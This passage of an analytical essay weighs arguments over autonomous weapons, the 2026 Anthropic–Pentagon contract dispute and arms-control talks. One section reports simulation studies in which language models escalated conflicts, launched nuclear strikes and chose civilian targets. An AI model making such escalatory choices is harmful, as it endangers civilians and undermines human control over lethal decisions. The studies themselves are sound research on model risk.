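The Red Cross objects that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of an attack. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. A commander must therefore judge whether an attack is legal without knowing who or what it will hit.

In 2021 the Red Cross said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. It worried that militaries were interested in using them in cities, against more kinds of target and with less supervision. The urban warfare in the essay comes close to what it feared. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the Red Cross again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

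People are harder for machines to identify than many military objects. The Harpy responds to radar signals, and, as Kallenborn says, a child walking down a street will not be carrying a powerful radar. A drone that recognises people by their appearance might mistake that child for a soldier. In 2021, Kallenborn called the systems of the time "highly brittle" and cited a study in which changing one pixel altered how a vision system classified an image. Image recognition has improved since then, but the relevant measure is still its error rate in a real battle.

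Even a small error rate is dangerous in a city. A drone might recognise 99 percent of fighters and mistake only 1 percent of civilians for fighters. In a field with ten fighters and ten civilians, it would flag about ten fighters and probably no civilians. With the same error rates, in a district with ten fighters and 990 civilians, it would flag about ten of each, so about half its targets would be civilians. Milley and Schmidt are therefore right to demand testing in real-world conditions, but a weapon that passes a test in the desert may still be unfit for a city.

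Responsibility is the other main difficulty. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2025 report that autonomous weapons would leave victims without a remedy, because it would be hard to hold an operator, commander or manufacturer liable for an attack that none of them foresaw. Schmidt's comparison with delegation does not solve this, because a drone, unlike a lieutenant, cannot face a court martial for a crime. It also cannot question an order or notice that someone is surrendering unless its designers anticipated the situation.

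This objection is weaker when a commander knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded street, because that decision is itself reckless. It is much stronger when the weapon passed its tests and the commander followed the rules, but the software still failed.

### Can precision spare civilians and soldiers?

Milley and Schmidt have a serious reply to these objections. They hope for fewer indiscriminate bombings and fewer dead soldiers, and they write that automation "could prove essential to saving civilian lives" because more fighting will take place in cities regardless of which weapons armies buy. A robot could also wait to be shot at before firing, which is hard for a frightened soldier to do.

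The argument that military AI spares soldiers is stronger than the argument that it spares civilians, and the Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv is one example of it sparing soldiers. The argument about civilians confuses hitting a target accurately with choosing the right one. The IDF says most of its munitions in Gaza were precision-guided. If Lavender identified the wrong man, precision guidance would make a bomb more likely to hit the wrong house.

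In 2026 Schmidt said that trained pilots of FPV drones had caused "minimal collateral damage" in the engagements he had seen, and that a $500 drone flying through one window was far better than artillery flattening a city block. The comparison is fair, though it rests on his own observations. But a person steers the drone, so the example supports small, accurate weapons and is little evidence for or against letting software choose their targets.

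Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, set out a better test in a 2013 report that Rešlová also reprints. Supporters of autonomous weapons argued that machines should be judged against how people actually behave in battle, which is often badly, rather than against perfection. If machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers, Heyns wrote, there might even be a duty to use them. Critics who reject every machine error need an answer to this argument. Milley and Schmidt do not compare autonomous weapons with soldiers fighting in a city.

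Milley and Schmidt themselves worry about total harm. They cite civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine and note that cheap drones make attacking much easier. Greater precision reduces total civilian deaths only if armies do not increase their attacks enough to offset it. If each strike killed half as many civilians but armies launched three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent.

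### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 these questions became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred Claude from "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

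Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current AI systems too unreliable to run them. Its chief executive made this argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which supported other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, and that a company statement said the latest contract wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and described its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

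Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell dismissed as fake the story that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. He said that a company's restrictions could jeopardise operations and endanger troops, and that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms", Common Dreams reports. In a memorandum, the Pentagon added that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used the model in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

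Both sides had reasonable arguments. An army needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to set military policy. But a developer may know its system's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a limit stated openly in a contract is different from secret interference.

"Lawful" was also a looser standard than Anthropic's, because American policy allowed autonomous weapons that passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have revised the directive since the essay appeared, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update to its definitions in July, which suggests that they had not changed by then. Milley and Schmidt want Washington to impose strict controls on its own military AI, but they do not consider what should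 happen when a supplier's limits are stricter than the government's.

In March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Courts have since disagreed with each other, partly because the government issued two designations under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product's operation, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. The appeals judges ruled on procurement law and did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

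On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

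## Escalation, rivalry and the case for a treaty

Contracts and court rulings can limit what one country's forces do with AI, but they do not govern a confrontation between two armed rivals that both rely on it. In Milley and Schmidt's worst case, AI pushes such a confrontation into war, even nuclear war. Their main evidence is a sentence that compares war games played by models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with "games conducted by humans", and they do not name a study.

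### What the war games found

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested models from the same three companies. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 games in all. The scenarios began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

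They then scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. On this scale, 30 de-escalations offset one nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount afterwards. GPT-3.5 escalated the most, with its average score rising from about 10 to 26 in the calm world. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

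Nuclear attacks were less common than the essay implies. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 per game in the calm world, or about 0.2 percent of the hundreds of actions that the eight countries take in each game. Meta's Llama 2 averaged 0.4 per game. Only GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training of the other four models, used nuclear weapons freely, in about 7 percent of its actions.

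Rivera and colleagues had no human players, and relied on earlier research when they remarked that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made a direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, giving the same crisis to 214 national security experts and to three OpenAI models. The players advised an American president about a stand-off with Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and then about how to respond when an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

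GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than the experts to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon, which is a cautious order, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon to pick targets. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the simulated advisers as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor substitutes for real people who disagree.

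Milley and Schmidt's sentence seems to combine findings from these two studies. The sudden nuclear escalation comes from games with no human players, and the comparison with people comes from a game whose options ranged from diplomacy to conventional strikes or an invasion.

Newer models give more reason for concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

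Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had run only games without a deadline would have thought the model restrained.

But the 95 percent figure comes from scenarios that Payne calls deliberately artificial, and it does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. The games had winners and losers, some briefings warned that an opportunity might not come again, and no people played for comparison. Such games can reveal that a model's behaviour is unstable and that small changes in the situation matter, but they cannot measure the probability of war.

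Payne also notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Armies are more likely to use them for advice and planning, where failures may be less dramatic. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets. Gemini averaged 0.9 such strikes per simulation, the fewest, and Llama averaged almost 3.5, the most. Drinkall does not claim that models adapted for military use would do the same. Still, the result is a good reason to extend the essay's demand for testing from weapons to planning software.

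### The 1983 false alarm

Milley and Schmidt's other evidence is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre outside Moscow when the system showed five American missiles on their way. Procedure required him to pass the alert up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles.

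Schmidt told Gardels that passing on the alert would "almost certainly" have triggered a retaliatory launch. That is hard to know, since Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alert too. The case better supports the narrower point that Petrov was a useful check because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the system did not take into account, had time to think, and was willing to depart from procedure. An officer who only confirmed what was on the screen would have passed on the alarm. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Petrov's decision as a kind of disobedience and ask whether military AI systems could allow for it.

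Schmidt insists on human decisions for nuclear weapons because a mistake could end civilisation and speed brings the least benefit there. He worries less about a machine that breaks down than about one that works "exactly as designed, with bad data". Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that at an event during Biden's presidency, Schmidt also wanted people to keep the final decision over drones and other autonomous weapons. By 2026 he applied that strict rule only to nuclear weapons.

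Schmidt also warned that AI may become good at finding the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack. A government that feared losing them might fire early, even if people made every launch decision.

The United States and China have agreed on the basic principle that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their talks in Geneva in May 2024 ended without a joint statement, but Biden and Xi both affirmed the principle when they met in Lima that November. Their political statement provided for no inspections, did not define control, and did not cover warning systems or conventional weapons. If Schmidt is right that nuclear decisions gain little from speed, it was also an easy promise to make. In 2026 he was still saying that the United States, China and Russia ought to be discussing what AI does to deterrence, which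 suggests that the dialogue the essay called essential had not reached that subject.

### Leadership or privilege

The essay proposes two separate sets of safeguards. The United States can carry out the first alone, by controlling its own systems and restricting other countries' access to military AI. The second, limited agreements between great powers, requires a rival's consent. Campaigners instead want a binding treaty that is open to all states and applies the same rules to each, including the United States.

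Milley and Schmidt write that great powers with formidable military technology "almost always have an overlapping interest in keeping it to themselves". An American official could see this as responsible leadership, since it might keep dangerous robots away from terrorists and careless governments. But a government without a large arms industry could reasonably see it as a privilege for the great powers, since the country racing to build the best autonomous weapons would also decide who was responsible enough to have them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, but its five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in return, whereas Milley and Schmidt offer other states no such concession.

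In the essay's defence, its proposal would have American forces accept the controls first and would penalise only states that refuse them. But economic restrictions would probably have the least effect on China and Russia, the rivals that most worry Milley and Schmidt, because both already make drones in large numbers.

In *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, Hartung criticizes a *New York Times* essay by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who had helped build the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. He complains that advocates of AI weapons ignore negotiated limits altogether. He argues that Shah and Kirchhoff's description of a "civilizational race" with China makes any guardrail look like a handicap, although limits would serve both countries in the long run.

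The complaint is only partly true of Milley and Schmidt. They call for talks with China and explain why Beijing might want them, but they never name a weapon or a use of AI that the two countries should give up.

### The asymmetry of restraint

Schmidt's strongest argument against relying on American restraint came two years after the essay, in the interview with Gardels. It runs as follows:

1. One army requires a person to authorise every shot, and its enemy does not.
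2. The less restricted army gains an advantage, or people believe that it does.
3. The cautious army risks defeat and the deaths of its soldiers.
4. Democracies cannot hold that position for long, so they abandon the rule.

Schmidt offers this as a warning. The claim about advantage is plausible where jamming is heavy but weaker elsewhere. Drones that choose their own targets may waste themselves on decoys or hit friendly troops, and nobody has published a comparison of them with human-controlled drones in the same battle. But Schmidt's argument depends only on governments believing in the advantage, and frightened governments may not wait for proof.

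Schmidt supports his claim about democracies with the example of poison gas in the First World War. European powers had pledged in 1899 not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain retaliated with gas at Loos five months later. As Schmidt says, the pledges failed once one side broke the taboo.

In the Second World War, by contrast, gas was rare on the battlefield, although Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held chemical weapons. The main exception was Japan, which used gas in China against an enemy that could not respond in kind. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of gas in war, but it had no inspectors, and fear of retaliation and doubts about gas's military value probably mattered more. Schmidt's example therefore shows that a promise alone may not survive a war, but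 not that restraint always collapses.

The success in limiting gas warfare may be hard to repeat with autonomous weapons. Armies could usually tell when an enemy had used gas, and they could threaten to use it in return. A soldier under attack may be unable to tell whether a pilot or software is guiding a drone, and threatening to retaliate with autonomous drones adds little to the danger an enemy already faces from piloted ones. Autonomy may also prove more useful than gas was, and so harder to give up.

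Supporters of arms control can accept most of Schmidt's premises and conclude that, if restraint fails because only one side practises it, both sides need the same rule. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might even insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, since a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one under human command. Jaworek reports that Schmidt also favoured agreements and treaties on AI, beginning with a "no-surprise" treaty under which countries would not test dangerous systems in secret.

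### Could anyone check?

Sceptics reply that a common rule is of little use if nobody can tell who is following it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone will wait for its operator. Even if an inspector found that it did, its owner could install different software the next day.

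Fujimoto and Benz take this objection seriously. They compare military AI with biology, where the same research serves both medicine and weapons and many private laboratories do the work. After decades of negotiation, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system. They think AI will probably be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Governments also fear that openness would expose weaknesses to an enemy.

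Milley and Schmidt's own policy would have the same problem. Washington could not fairly restrict states that reject its safeguards unless it could tell which states were applying them. A government could announce strict human command, accept American technology and then change the settings to loosen that command.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in solving this. They propose ways for countries to inspect one another's code, training data and logs without revealing more than necessary. If the logs were genuine, they could at least help investigators reconstruct an attack. Another proposal is to monitor the computing power that countries devote to military AI, although researchers would first have to test whether it is a good guide to the danger. Monitoring might work for the large models that help plan operations,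 but it would probably miss software small enough to run on a cheap drone.

They also concede that the time may not be right for formal AI arms control. Until it is, countries could use confidence-building measures, which rely on sharing information rather than on agreed limits. Schmidt's "no-surprise" treaty would do much the same. Neither would stop an army from fielding autonomous weapons, but both could reduce the chance that a test or an accident is mistaken for an attack.

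### Geneva, November 2026

Campaigners had hoped that the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, would start negotiations on binding rules. In October, Ireland, France, Germany, Brazil and 46 other states had asked for an expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count showing wider support, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

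Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. Bot Mutiny describes the American position as largely leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. That position is close to Milley and Schmidt's demand that the United States police its own weapons, but they also wanted to put pressure on other states.

Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority could not outvote its opponents. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the text was an undertaking to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "elaborate"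 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It does not specify what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding, and any party can still block the result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

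Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, which had been weakening the text together since an expert meeting in September. In the account of the last night, however, the decisive objections came from Russia alone, and Stanciuc also writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States is therefore to blame more for weakening the proposal than for the final veto. Even so, its role was far from the "aggressive U.S. leadership" that Milley and Schmidt had called for.

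Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did this, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies and stigmatize the weapons. But if Russia and China stayed out, it would not relieve the pressure Schmidt describes, because an army facing either of them would still have to decide whether to keep its own people in the loop.
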